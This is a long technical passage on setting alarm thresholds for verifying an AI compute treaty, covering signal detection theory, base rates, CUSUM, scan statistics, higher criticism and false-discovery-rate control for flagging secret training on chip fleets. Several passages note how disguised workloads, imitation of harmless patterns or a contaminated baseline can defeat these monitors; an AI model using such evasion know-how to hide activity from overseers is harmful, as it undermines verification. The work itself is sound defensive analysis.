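Signal detection theory is the standard way to analyse where to set a threshold. Engineers first developed it for radar in the Second World War, according to a report on airport screening, *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns, 2022).

The theory starts from two distributions of scores, one for compliant cases and one for violations. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates it with eye pressure, which tends to be higher in people with glaucoma. In its invented example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a pressure from 10 to 40 could come from either group. A threshold of 30 misses the diseased eyes below it and wrongly flags the healthy eyes above it. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but flags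 more healthy people, and raising it does the reverse.

This trade gets worse as the two distributions get closer together. The usual measure of their separation is d-prime (*d′*), the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. The simplest model assumes that both distributions are bell-shaped and equally wide. A *d′* of zero means the score is useless. Scurich and colleagues list typical values from other fields, including 0.8 for eyewitnesses identifying faces, 1.0 for tornado forecasts, 2.0 for a common blood test for prostate cancer and 1.5 to 2.7 for lie detectors, and note that values of 3 or more are rare.

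On the same model, Rahman and Tajdari's error rates imply a *d′* of about 4.2. Their classifier is therefore a much better test than a lie detector, but with 100 chips secretly training, more than 98% of its flags would still be false. Its *d′* also depends on what the cheater does, and would fall to about 1.7 against the disguise it caught only 43% of the time, if the false-alarm rate stayed at 3.06%.

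Rahman and Tajdari point out that users can move the classifier's threshold without retraining it. They expect a regulator looking for hidden training to want a lower threshold than a cloud company trying not to bother its customers. The next table shows what the model predicts for the reference fleet as the threshold rises. Only the first row uses measured error rates.

| False-alarm rate per check | False flags per sweep with no cheating | Detection probability per check | Share of flags true, 2,000 chips training | Share of flags true, 100 chips training |
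|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.06% | 6,120 | 98.9% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 2,000 | 97% | 49% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 86% | 90% | 30% |
| 0.01% | 20 | 67% | 99% | 77% |

These figures, in which a verifier gets rid of nearly all its false flags by giving up a third of its detections, are probably too optimistic. The lower rows depend on the extreme tail of the honest distribution, and real tails are often fatter than a bell curve's. If some honest workloads closely resemble training, as the earlier tests suggest, they will keep scoring highly, and raising the threshold will remove fewer false flags. The verifier would need tens of thousands of clean checks to confirm a false-flag rate of 0.01%.

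Disguises make the trade-off between false alarms and detection much worse. Against the disguise that is hardest to detect, raising the threshold from the table's first row to its last would cut the chance of detection per check from 43% to about 2%.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection probability against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It starts where the verifier flags nothing and both rates are zero, and ends where the verifier flags everything and both are 100%. A useless test's curve is a straight line between these endpoints, while a good test's curve rises steeply and then levels off. The slope at any point equals the likelihood ratio of a score exactly at that threshold, so a steep slope means a strict threshold.

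Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the chance that a random violation scores higher than a random compliant case. For a *d′* of 4.2, the area is about 0.998. That figure averages over all false-alarm rates, including rates too high for any treaty, such as 20% or 50% per check, so a verifier should care mainly about the far left of the curve, where the false-alarm rate is well below 1%.

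### Improving the evidence

Moving the threshold along a curve reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better evidence raises the curve itself, so both can fall. Swets and colleagues describe an experiment in which six general radiologists judged whether abnormalities on 118 mammograms were cancer. The radiologists first read the images in their usual way, then read them again months later with a checklist of features and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the checklist and estimate raised detection from 67% to 80%. The radiologists could instead have kept detection at 67% and cut false alarms from 20% to 8%.

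For chips, a second instrument could have the same effect. Rahman and Tajdari found that several disguises made the computer's ordinary processor work much harder. The AI chip's own readings did not include the power used for this work, but those from a meter at the wall socket did. On their desktop machine, everything except the AI chip drew 68 to 80 watts during normal AI and scientific work, and 180 to 230 watts under four of the disguises.

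If two measurements are equally good and their errors are independent, using both multiplies *d′* by the square root of 2, or about 1.4. That would raise *d′* from 1.7 to 2.4 against the hardest disguise. The verifier could keep the false-alarm rate at 3.06% and raise detection from 43% to 70%, or keep detection at 43% and cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5%. The gain is smaller when the errors are related, and reading the same faulty sensor twice adds almost nothing.

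### Fixing the false-alarm rate

However good the evidence is, someone still has to choose a point on the curve. The simplest method is to decide how many false flags are tolerable and then detect as much as possible within that limit. Neyman and Pearson (1933) provided the theory in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. They thought probability could provide a rule for acting which ensured that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong", but could not by itself show whether a particular hypothesis was true.

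Neyman and Pearson's main result, now known as the Neyman-Pearson lemma, concerns a choice between two fully specified possibilities, such as "this chip is running the declared job" and "this chip is running this particular hidden job". Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Neyman-Pearson lemma* states that, for any given false-alarm rate, a test based on the likelihood ratio is the most powerful, meaning that no other test detects more violations.

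Each possible reading has some probability under compliance and some probability under a violation. Flagging a reading adds its probability under compliance to the false-alarm rate and its probability under a violation to the detection rate. The readings with the highest likelihood ratio, meaning the violation probability divided by the compliance probability, therefore add the most detection for each unit of false-alarm rate. The verifier flags those first and works down the list until it reaches the highest false-alarm rate it can tolerate. The likelihood ratio of the last reading flagged is the threshold.

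Suppose inspectors can look into 20 false flags per sweep of the reference fleet. That allows a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per check. At that rate, under the bell-curve model, the classifier would detect 67% of undisguised training per check. The parties could agree on this threshold without estimating how likely cheating is.

The lemma has a practical weakness here because a violation can take many forms, and the best test for undisguised training may not be the best for training hidden among chatbot traffic. The verifier has to choose which violations to design the test for, then report the test's detection probability for the others as well.

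A fixed rate can also be too strict for the evidence available. Scurich and colleagues calculated that holding one kind of error to 1% raises the other to about 90% when *d′* is 1, and to 62% when *d′* is 2. If a treaty promised very few false flags from a weak check, the check would therefore miss most violations.

### Weighing the costs

The alternative is to put a price on each error. The verifier should act on a piece of evidence when the expected cost of ignoring it is higher than the expected cost of acting. That happens when the odds of a violation, given the evidence, exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Those odds are the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the rule is to act when:

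likelihood ratio > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The fuller version in Swets and colleagues also includes the benefits of correct decisions. It adds the benefit of a correct pass to the cost of a false alarm, and the benefit of a detection to the cost of a miss.

If one chip in 10,000 is in violation and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the verifier should act when the likelihood ratio exceeds about 100. This threshold is the prior odds against a violation (9,999) multiplied by the relative harm of a false alarm (1/100). A chip at the threshold has only about a 1% chance of being in violation, but acting still makes sense because a miss is so much worse than a false alarm.

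A flag from the classifier at its published threshold has a likelihood ratio of 32, so it would not be enough. But 32 is an average over all flagged scores, from borderline to very high. The bell-curve model predicts that if the verifier acted only on scores with individual ratios of 100 or more, it would get about 140 false flags per sweep and have an 84% chance per check of detecting undisguised training.

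The "action" matters because the formula includes the burden it imposes. Rerunning a check automatically takes little effort, while sending inspectors into a data centre could expose commercial secrets and start a diplomatic argument. A flag might easily justify the automatic check but not the visit. In such cases, Swets and colleagues suggest setting two or three thresholds, each triggering a stronger response than the last. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies with a waiting time as a similar compromise in computer security, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector pointless.

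### When nobody knows the base rate

The verifier of a compute treaty would have no past cases of cheating from which to estimate a base rate, whereas a hospital can estimate how common a disease is by counting past patients. Scher and Thiergart give one reason a state might cheat, which is that the benefits of a more capable AI system go mainly to its developer while everyone shares the risk of catastrophe. The verifier cannot derive a probability of cheating from that incentive. The base rate in Axelsson's calculation was also a guess, as he acknowledged.

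The next table shows how much the guessed base rate matters. Its second column converts each base rate into the chance that a 5,000-chip run is under way, assuming the only alternative is no violation. The other columns give the likelihood ratio needed before the verifier should act.

| Base rate per chip | Chance of a 5,000-chip run | Miss 10 times as costly | Miss 100 times as costly | Miss 1,000 times as costly |
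|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 40% | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.004% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

A single flag, with its ratio of 32, is enough to act on in only half of these cases, so we can't use the formula to decide whether to respond to one flag when the inputs are this uncertain. Overestimating the base rate tenfold has almost the same effect as overestimating the harm from a miss tenfold, so people who seem to disagree about one often disagree about the other.

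The verifier and the inspected state would probably disagree about the base rate and about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose the verifier believes the base rate is one in 10,000 and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, while the inspected state believes the base rate is one in a million and a miss is 10 times as bad. The verifier would want to act at a likelihood ratio of 10, and the inspected state at 100,000. On the bell-curve model, the verifier's threshold would produce about 840 false flags per sweep and detect 94% of undisguised training per check. The inspected state's threshold would produce about one false flag every eight sweeps and detect 25%.

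No calculation can settle which side is right about how bad a missed violation is compared with a false alarm. Neyman and Pearson compared the problem to an old question about how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner. They wrote that whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one depends on things like the punishment and the danger to the public, and that mathematics could only show how to control the two risks. Governments may also prefer not to disclose how they weigh the two errors. *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* (Herzog, 2016) observes that decision makers in health care are often unable or reluctant to reveal how they weigh harms against benefits. Diplomats would have an extra reason for reluctance, because it would help a cheater to know how seriously they take a missed violation.

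A single flag is not close to proof anywhere in the table. Even if there were a 40% chance of a run, a flagged chip would have only a 25% chance of being part of it, and at a base rate of one in 10,000 the chance is 0.3%. To get from that base rate to the 90% confidence mentioned earlier, the verifier would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 90,000. One classifier reading will not provide that, so the verifier must combine many flags or investigate by other means. Baker and colleagues list ambiguous findings among the broader challenges for verification, though they think this problem may be manageable.

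A deeper problem with putting a base rate into the formula is that the threshold may change that rate. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, distinguishes between carrying an umbrella in case of rain and speeding when the police might be on patrol. Rain does not depend on who has an umbrella, but drivers and police respond to each other. He calls treating a rational opponent like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy.

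A simple game shows the effect. Suppose the verifier loses 1 unit by investigating and 100 units by leaving a violation uninvestigated. The verifier should always investigate if the chance of cheating is above 1%, in which case the state should stop cheating, and never investigate if the chance is below 1%, in which case the state should cheat. The only stable outcome is for the state to cheat exactly 1% of the time and for the verifier to investigate just often enough to make cheating and honesty equally attractive to the state. The base rate in this game is therefore set by the verifier's losses, and a smaller loss from investigating would make cheating rarer. Governments presumably don't decide at random whether to cheat, but the game shows why a base rate observed under one threshold may not hold under another.

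Airport security in the United States has tried to deal with this by making its decisions less predictable. Scurich and colleagues report that the Transportation Security Administration selected passengers for faster screening partly at random, with better odds for those who seemed lower risk, so that an attacker could not count on being selected. But in their calculations for a *d′* of 2, a moderate amount of randomness raised the average of the two error rates from 16% to 30%.

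For a treaty text, a fixed false-alarm rate looks more workable than a formula based on base rates and the harm from each kind of error. Both sides can compare the rate with the record of past flags, and neither has to estimate how likely the other is to cheat. The rate still implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. On the bell-curve model, a limit of 20 false flags per sweep implies that a miss is about 11 times as bad if the base rate is one in 10,000, or about 1,100 times as bad if it is one in a million. But two governments could accept the limit without agreeing on the ratio or the base rate, because each could judge how much of a burden 20 unnecessary inquiries per sweep would be.

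## How can scattered flags be ignored while a pattern is caught?

The simplest rule would be to treat any flag as an alarm. Hourly checks on the reference fleet of 200,000 chips come to about 1.75 billion checks a year (200,000 × 24 × 365). For this rule to produce only one false alarm a decade, the false-alarm rate would have to be near 6 in 100 billion per check. The rate for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, 3.06%, is about 500 million times too high. Even if an instrument reached the required rate, the verifier would need about 50 billion checks without a false alarm to confirm it by the 3/*n* rule, which is 30 years of data from the whole fleet.

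A failed check also doesn't show what caused it. According to the working draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a stray cosmic ray, a software bug and an attempt at evasion can all produce the same mismatch. The draft warns that the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every bug as a violation. But if a cheater can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, the checks deter less. The draft proposes that the two sides agree in advance on a rate of faults beyond which suspicion begins. Such a fault budget sets how many unexplained flags are allowed per period before further inquiry.

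### Counting flags

Suppose the verifier checks each chip once a day, with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 per check. A compliant fleet of 200,000 chips then produces an average of 20 false flags a day. If faults on different chips are independent, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, unconnected events. Its standard deviation is the square root of the average, or about 4.5, so nearly every day has between 11 and 29 flags. Chance alone produces 38 or more flags on about 0.02% of days, or about once in 12 to 13 years. The parties could agree to treat up to 37 flags a day as routine and set the alarm threshold at 38.

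Now suppose 5,000 chips are working on an undeclared run, disguised so well that each has only a 1% chance of raising a flag on any day. On average, these chips raise 50 flags a day and the 195,000 compliant chips raise 19.5, for a total of about 70. The chance of staying below the alarm threshold of 38 is about one in 70,000, so the alarm is nearly certain to go off on the first day, even though the check misses 99% of the violating chips each day.

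This works because detecting that something is wrong in the fleet is easier than identifying which chips are responsible. The rule is less reliable against an even better disguise. If each violating chip has only a 0.1% chance of raising a flag, the expected count is 24.5. The fleet would then reach 38 flags on only about 0.7% of days, and a 90-day run would have a 46% chance of causing an alarm. This harder-to-detect run is a useful test case for the other methods below.

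### When faults arrive together

The count rule assumes that faults are independent, and it fails badly when they are even slightly related. Correlation measures how strongly two chips' flags go together, from 0 for unrelated chips to 1 for chips that always raise flags on the same days. If every pair of chips has the same correlation *ρ*, the variance of the daily count (the square of its standard deviation) is:

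variance = *Np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *N* is the number of chips and *p* is the false-alarm rate per check. With 200,000 chips and a correlation of 0.0001, the part in square brackets is 21, so the variance is 21 times as large as it would be without correlation. A correlation that small would be too weak to notice between two chips, but its effect adds up across the fleet's 20 billion pairs. The standard deviation rises from 4.5 flags to about 20, so a count of 38 becomes ordinary.

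How often the fleet reaches 38 flags in a day depends on what causes the correlation. Suppose the whole fleet's flag rate varies from day to day, perhaps with the weather or the mix of jobs, and follows an exponential distribution, which gives this correlation. The fleet would then reach 38 flags about one day in six. To restore a rate of one false alarm in 12 to 13 years, the verifier would have to raise the threshold to 173. At that threshold, the 5,000-chip run that was almost certain to cause an alarm on its first day would have about a 0.2% chance of causing one each day.

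A different cause can give almost the same correlation. If chance faults produce 18 flags a day, and a bad software update flags another 200 chips about once in 100 days, the average is still 20 flags a day. The count rule then gives a false alarm about every 100 days instead of every six. These alarms are also much easier to investigate, because the 200 extra flags all have one cause.

Real counts vary much more than counts of independent events would. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* (Mathes, Lall and colleagues, 2017) reports that visits to New York City hospital emergency departments for respiratory complaints averaged 793 a day. If the visits were independent, the standard deviation would be about 28, but it was 218, so the variance was 60 times as large. Seasons and days of the week account for some of this variation,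 and a statistical model can subtract their effects. Chips probably have similar cycles, caused by things such as summer heat and monthly maintenance.

Correlation can also widen the spread of honest scores on a given day. In an example from *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008), which concerns tests on thousands of genes at once, a 10% wider spread more than doubles the number of results beyond three standard deviations. The effect is larger at more extreme thresholds. At the one-in-10,000 threshold, a 10% wider spread would produce about 72 flags in a day with nobody cheating, slightly more than the fleet produces with 5,000 chips on the disguised run.

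### Sorting flags by what the chips share

Common-cause faults are a normal part of running a large cluster. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes several power events that made an entire fleet unusable. In the same project, a bug in one version of the software that links the chips made failed network cards show up as stalled jobs instead of crashes. Every machine with that version would have had the same misleading symptom.

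Meta found two other kinds of clustering in a recurring training job on about 32,000 chips. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a bug in firmware, the software built into a device, caused a growing number of storage drives to stop accepting new data. They also traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent data corruption to seven machines. If the 37 had struck at random among about 4,000 machines, assuming eight chips in each, nearly every one would have hit a different machine. The simulation study *AIReSim* (2026) calls such repeated failures systematic and notes that operators cannot identify in advance which machines are prone to them.

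The verifier can tell many of these cases apart by checking what the flagged chips have in common. The table contrasts a bad update with a large coordinated workload.

| Grouping | Bad update | Coordinated workload |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware version | Flags follow the new version, and chips without it stay clear | Flags appear on whatever versions the cluster has |
| Site | Flags appear wherever someone installed the update | Flags appear at one site, or at several with fast links |
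| Network | Flagged chips need not exchange data | Flagged chips exchange data heavily and regularly |
| Time | Flags start after installation and stop after a repair | Flags start and stop with a job |

Suppose 10% of the fleet has just installed an update, and the day's count is 70 flags. If the update is unrelated to the flags, about seven of them should be on updated chips. If 52 are on updated chips and 18 are elsewhere, the rest of the fleet looks normal and the update is the likely cause. The verifier can treat the 52 as one incident while engineers investigate, and keep counting the other flags as usual. If seven are on updated chips and 63 are elsewhere, the update does not explain the rise.

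The comparison fails when the groups coincide. If an operator installs new firmware only on the cluster that is about to start a large job, either the firmware or the job could explain the flags. The parties could avoid this by requiring operators to install updates in stages, on chips chosen at random. They could also reverse the update on half of the flagged chips and see whether the flags on those chips stop. To check for suspected silent corruption, Meta ran identical training work several times on one machine and compared the saved results. Salpekar and colleagues say that investigations of numerical errors took several hours to several days, so the verifier can't expect an immediate answer.

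Some disturbances affect every chip in a group by a similar amount, and the verifier can subtract them before it counts flags. *Simultaneous inference* (2008) suggests doing this for a fault in a gene-reading machine by adjusting each score by the median and spread of the scores around it. For chips, that might mean comparing each power reading with the median for its building, so that a hot afternoon would not flag the whole building. But if the inspected state used every chip in the building for a secret run, the same adjustment would remove the evidence. The verifier should keep the original readings and check the building's median against its own history.

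Correlated flags alone do not show intent. Any large declared job makes thousands of chips behave alike, and if the operator has misjudged the power it needs, all of them may raise flags together. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) describe a similar problem in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, with a detector that looks for the regular rise and fall in power during training. Offline batch inference and a chip's own power controller can produce a similar rhythm. They suggest keeping a list of known harmless patterns for each facility, though an operator who knew the list could try to imitate one of the patterns.

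### Small shifts that last

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses from day to day, so it can detect a change too small to stand out on any single day. The version for daily flag counts is:

*S* today = max(0, *S* yesterday + today's flags − 20 − *k*)

The 20 is the expected count, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. With *k* set to 2, a day adds to the total only if it has more than 22 flags. If the total starts at zero, daily counts of 20, 26, 25 and 19 bring it to 0, 4, 7 and 4. The total cannot go below zero, so a quiet year does not offset the flags from a later violation.

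*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017), which applies the test to sensors in industrial systems, chooses the allowance first and then the threshold, which determines the average time until a false alarm (the average run length). With an allowance of 2 and a threshold of 35, a standard approximation gives about one false alarm in 12 years for the reference fleet, close to the rate of the 38-flag rule.

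During the fainter run, at 24.5 flags a day, the total grows by an average of 2.5 a day and reaches 35 in about two weeks. The 38-flag rule would take about five months on average to catch the run, and a 90-day run would be over by then.

No test has the shortest delay for every possible starting date of a change, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work. Lorden fixed the average time until a false alarm and then minimised the expected delay in the worst case. He showed that the CUSUM is close to the best possible test by this measure when false alarms are very rare. The proof assumes that the verifier knows how the readings behave before and after the change. An alarm also doesn't identify the cause of the change. If ageing chips gradually increased the honest rate from 20 flags a day to 24.5, the CUSUM would raise an alarm just as it would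 for a secret run.

Kimpson and colleagues used a related method to combine evidence over time. They simulated a data centre's power draw and scored it in five-minute windows. For each window they found *p*, the share of honest windows with a score at least as high, and converted it to a measure of evidence, *e* = 1/(2√*p*). They multiplied these values over the day and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. A window that scored above all 5,000 honest windows in the comparison set would multiply the product by about 35, so two in a row would be enough to raise an alarm. A window in the middle of the honest range would multiply it by 0.7.

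When nobody is cheating, *e* averages 1, so the product behaves like a gambler's money in a series of fair bets. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most one chance in 1,000 of ever reaching $1,000, so the verifier can check the product after every window without raising the false-alarm rate above 0.1%. In 2,000 simulated days without a hidden run, this running test gave three false alarms. A simpler rule that counted flagged windows gave two, but it detected fewer hidden runs and required the verifier to decide in advance when to check. Against one strategy for disguising training, the running test detected 68% of runs within an hour and all of them within six hours.

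A running product also includes the results from honest days, which can delay detection. After a day of 288 honest windows it would typically have fallen to about 10⁻²⁴, and a run that started the next morning would have to make up that deficit. The CUSUM avoids this by never going below zero, but it will eventually give a false alarm on any honest fleet. The 0.1% limit also assumes that honest windows are independent. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a real facility's false alarms could be more correlated than those in their simulation, and recommend calibrating the test on each facility's own data.

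### Clusters

A scan statistic looks for a group of neighbouring units with more flags than expected. Health departments use it to find local outbreaks of disease. Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues (2005), in *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection*, describe a version for New York that needs only a count of cases by place and day. It works as follows:

1. Draw many overlapping windows, each covering an area and the last one to seven days.
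2. Calculate the expected cases for each place and day by multiplying that place's share of all cases by the day's total, and add these up over the window.
3. Score each window by how far the observed count *c* exceeds the expected count *μ*, using the ratio (*c*/*μ*)^*c* × ((*C* − *c*)/(*C* − *μ*))^(*C* − *c*), where *C* is the total number of cases. Keep the highest score.
4. Shuffle the dates among the cases, find the highest score again, and repeat this 999 times.
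5. If the real score ranks *R*th among all 1,000, its probability by chance is *R*/1,000.

Shuffling accounts for the huge number of windows, because each shuffled dataset has the same chance as the real data to produce a striking cluster somewhere. It keeps each place's total and each day's total unchanged, so neither a hospital that is always busy nor a bad day for the whole city causes an alarm. Kulldorff and colleagues also express each result as a waiting time. The strongest signal in their analysis by home address was 63 cases of diarrhoea over two days in 17 neighbouring postal areas, where 34.7 were expected. Chance alone would produce a signal that strong about once every 5.5 years. The signal came just before a sharp rise in cases across the city.

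For chips, the windows should group by network connection as well as by location. Suppose the reference fleet occupies 40 buildings of 5,000 chips each. Each building averages half a flag a day, and some building will have seven or more in a day by chance about once in 68 years. If the fainter run fills one building, it produces an average of five flags a day there and has a 24% chance of reaching seven on any given day. The expected wait for detection is about four days, compared with two weeks for the CUSUM.

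If the state spreads the same run evenly over all 40 buildings, each building expects about 0.6 flags a day and this test is nearly useless. The network can still reveal the group, because chips training together have to exchange data. Salpekar and colleagues keep the most time-sensitive traffic inside one building or part of one, and link copies of the model in other buildings by less frequent exchanges. A verifier could treat all the chips in such an arrangement as one window. (The monitors of the nuclear test ban also combine detections from separate places, when they link signals from several seismic stations to one event.)

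The New York version calculated what was normal from only the last 30 days of data. A secret run that had already filled a building for 30 days would therefore look normal for that building. A verifier would need a longer history, ideally from before the treaty gave anyone a reason to cheat.

Missing data can also cause false alarms. When the New York team first tried the scan, it produced several highly significant apparent outbreaks that came from incomplete hospital records. If data are missing in one place, the expected counts elsewhere can be too low. The team therefore left out the affected hospitals or days. A verifier would have to do the same for chips under repair, and record which readings it left out.

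A later comparison in New York had disappointing results. Mathes and colleagues added simulated outbreaks to real hospital data and set each method to give false alarms on 5% of days. The best method for citywide outbreaks, which forecasts each day's count from past levels and seasonal patterns, detected 19% of them, while the CUSUM detected less than 2%. For local outbreaks, an ordinary scan over space detected 3%, and the version that shuffles dates detected none. For every method, fewer than 7% of alarms were true.

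Those outbreaks were much harder to detect than the runs in the examples here. The added respiratory cases averaged 20 a day on top of 793, while the 5,000-chip run with a 1% chance of a flag per chip adds 50 flags to a background of 20. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on formulas that assume independent faults. The verifier could run a similar test by adding simulated violations to real chip data and counting how many each method finds.

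### Weak signals on a few chips

The tests described so far count flags, so they ignore how close the other chips came to the threshold. Higher criticism uses all the scores. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea in 1976 with a story about a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level. A senior researcher points out that chance alone should have produced 12.5. Tukey suggested measuring how far the total differs from chance:

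score = √*N* × (fraction significant − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95)

The psychologist's score is −0.43. Tukey suggested that a score of 2 or more would mean the results as a whole were unlikely to be due to chance.

*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) extended this by trying every significance level and keeping the highest score. For a fleet, the verifier would convert each chip's reading to a *p*-value, the share of honest readings at least as extreme, and sort the *p*-values from smallest to largest. It would then compare the *i*th *p*-value with *i*/*N*, roughly its expected value if nobody is cheating. The score at each point is the gap between the two divided by the gap's usual variation.

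Because the test tries many significance levels, its threshold has to be higher than Tukey's. In simulations in Donoho and Jin's *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2015), a version that ignores the very smallest *p*-values had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per test with a threshold of about 5. That threshold hardly changed as the number of *p*-values combined rose from 1,000 to 125,000. At that rate, a test run once a day would raise a false alarm about every 2.7 years.

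The next table shows why trying many levels helps. In the first case, all 5,000 chips on a secret run have readings one standard deviation above normal. In the second, the disguise works perfectly except on 25 chips, whose readings are 4.5 standard deviations above normal. The figures assume bell-shaped scores and independent chips.

| Level per check | False flags if all chips comply | Score with 5,000 chips slightly high | Score with 25 chips very high |
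|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,000 | 10.7 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 9.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.01% | 20 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.001% | 2 | 1.9 | 10.5 |

At the 0.01% level used for the 38-flag rule, neither case reaches a score of 5. Higher criticism would detect both, because each scores above 10 at some other level, and the verifier would not have to guess the right level in advance.

Donoho and Jin proved that, in very large samples, higher criticism can detect any signal that the best possible test could, even if nobody knows how common or strong the signal is. Their theory concerns signals in fewer than about √*N* places, which is about 450 chips in the reference fleet. By their formula, a group of 100 chips would need readings at least about 1.7 standard deviations above normal to be detectable. A run at the illustrative limit uses far more than 450 chips, so simpler tests can often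 detect it too. The theory is more relevant if the disguise fails on only a few chips a day, and those chips keep changing. This resembles one use they suggest, detecting secret radio messages that jump between frequencies.

The main danger is an inaccurate model of honest behaviour. If the fleet's readings spread 10% more widely than the baseline data, the score at the 5% level would be about 36 even if nobody were cheating. The statistician Bradley Efron proposed estimating the honest distribution from the scores being tested, a remedy discussed in *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024). Donoho and Jin (2015) use a simple version on gene data, subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation.

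This correction can also remove a real signal. Applied to the table's first case, it reduces the highest score from 10.7 to about 2.6, because the 5,000 chips slightly raise the average and widen the spread. It barely affects the second case. A verifier who corrects for daily changes in the whole fleet loses some ability to detect a faint run on many chips, so they have to watch the average and the spread separately.

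The baseline itself may contain a violation. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested the effect of including training in the data used to set a threshold. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, adding 18 windows of training to 340 windows of honest work reduced detection of a hidden run to zero. The 18 windows were just over 5% of the total, so they could make up all of the 5% that the threshold leaves above it. The monitor gave no sign of the problem. A verifier can check a monitor with a positive control, which means running a known training job to see if the monitor flags it. That check did not help here, because the monitor still flagged more than 99.66% of undisguised training.

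### Choosing which chips to inspect

After an alarm, inspectors need to know which chips to look at. False-discovery-rate control produces a list of suspects and limits the expected share of them that are innocent. The usual method, Benjamini-Hochberg, sorts the chips by *p*-value, from smallest to largest. It then finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th *p*-value is no greater than *qk*/*N*, where *q* is the acceptable share of innocent chips on the list, and lists the first *k* chips.

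With *q* set at 10%, the verifier could list 100 chips if the hundredth-smallest *p*-value was 0.00005 or less. A compliant fleet of 200,000 would have about ten chips with *p*-values that small, so about 10% of the list should be false alarms. In the table's second case, where the disguise fails on 25 chips, the method would list about 16, including one or two false alarms. In the first case it would usually find nothing, because none of the 5,000 chips stands out enough by itself.

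This makes it a poor alarm. In a compliant fleet every chip on the list has been flagged falsely, so a limit of 10% allows the method to produce a list on one day in ten. It works better after another test has raised the alarm, or for choosing chips to recheck automatically.

Correlation affects this method too, because its original guarantee covers only independent tests and some kinds of positive correlation. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020) compares it with the Benjamini-Yekutieli version, which is valid under any correlation but requires smaller *p*-values, by a factor that grows with the number of tests. For the reference fleet, that factor is about 13. The paper's own method replaces *p*-values with e-values, the kind of evidence Kimpson and colleagues multiplied together, and in simulations it usually made slightly more discoveries than Benjamini-Yekutieli. As *Microarrays,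 Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* points out, every procedure for running many tests at once goes wrong if the honest baseline is wrong.

### Sharing the false-alarm allowance

A verifier would probably want several of these tests, since each suits a different kind of violation and has its own innocent explanations.

| Pattern | Suitable test | Innocent cause to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden rise across the fleet | Daily count | Bad update or power event |
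| Small rise that lasts for weeks | CUSUM | Ageing chips or a new mix of jobs |
| Flags concentrated in linked chips | Scan statistic | Local cooling fault, or missing data elsewhere |
| Clear signs on a few chips, or faint signs on many | Higher criticism | Inaccurate baseline |
| Individual chips that stand out after an alarm | False-discovery-rate control | Defective chips |

Each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. In the independent fleet, the 38-flag rule would give a false alarm about every 12.6 years, the CUSUM every 12 years, the seven-flag building rule every 68 years, and higher criticism every 2.7 years. Together they could give one as often as every 1.8 years. The true rate would be somewhat lower, because the tests use the same data, so some of their false alarms would coincide. Higher criticism contributes two-thirds of the total, so its threshold is the first one to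 raise.

Suppose the treaty allows one false alarm in ten years from the four tests combined. If they share this equally, each may give one false alarm in 40 years. Raising the count rule's threshold from 38 flags to 40 would meet that limit, and the 5,000-chip run with a 1% chance of a flag per chip would still be almost certain to cause an alarm on the first day. The CUSUM's threshold would rise from 35 to about 41, so it would take two or three days longer to detect the fainter run. Higher criticism would need a threshold stricter than any that Donoho and Jin tabulate, so the verifier would have to find it by simulation. If the fleet's flag rate varied as in the correlated example, the count threshold would have to rise from 173 to about 197.

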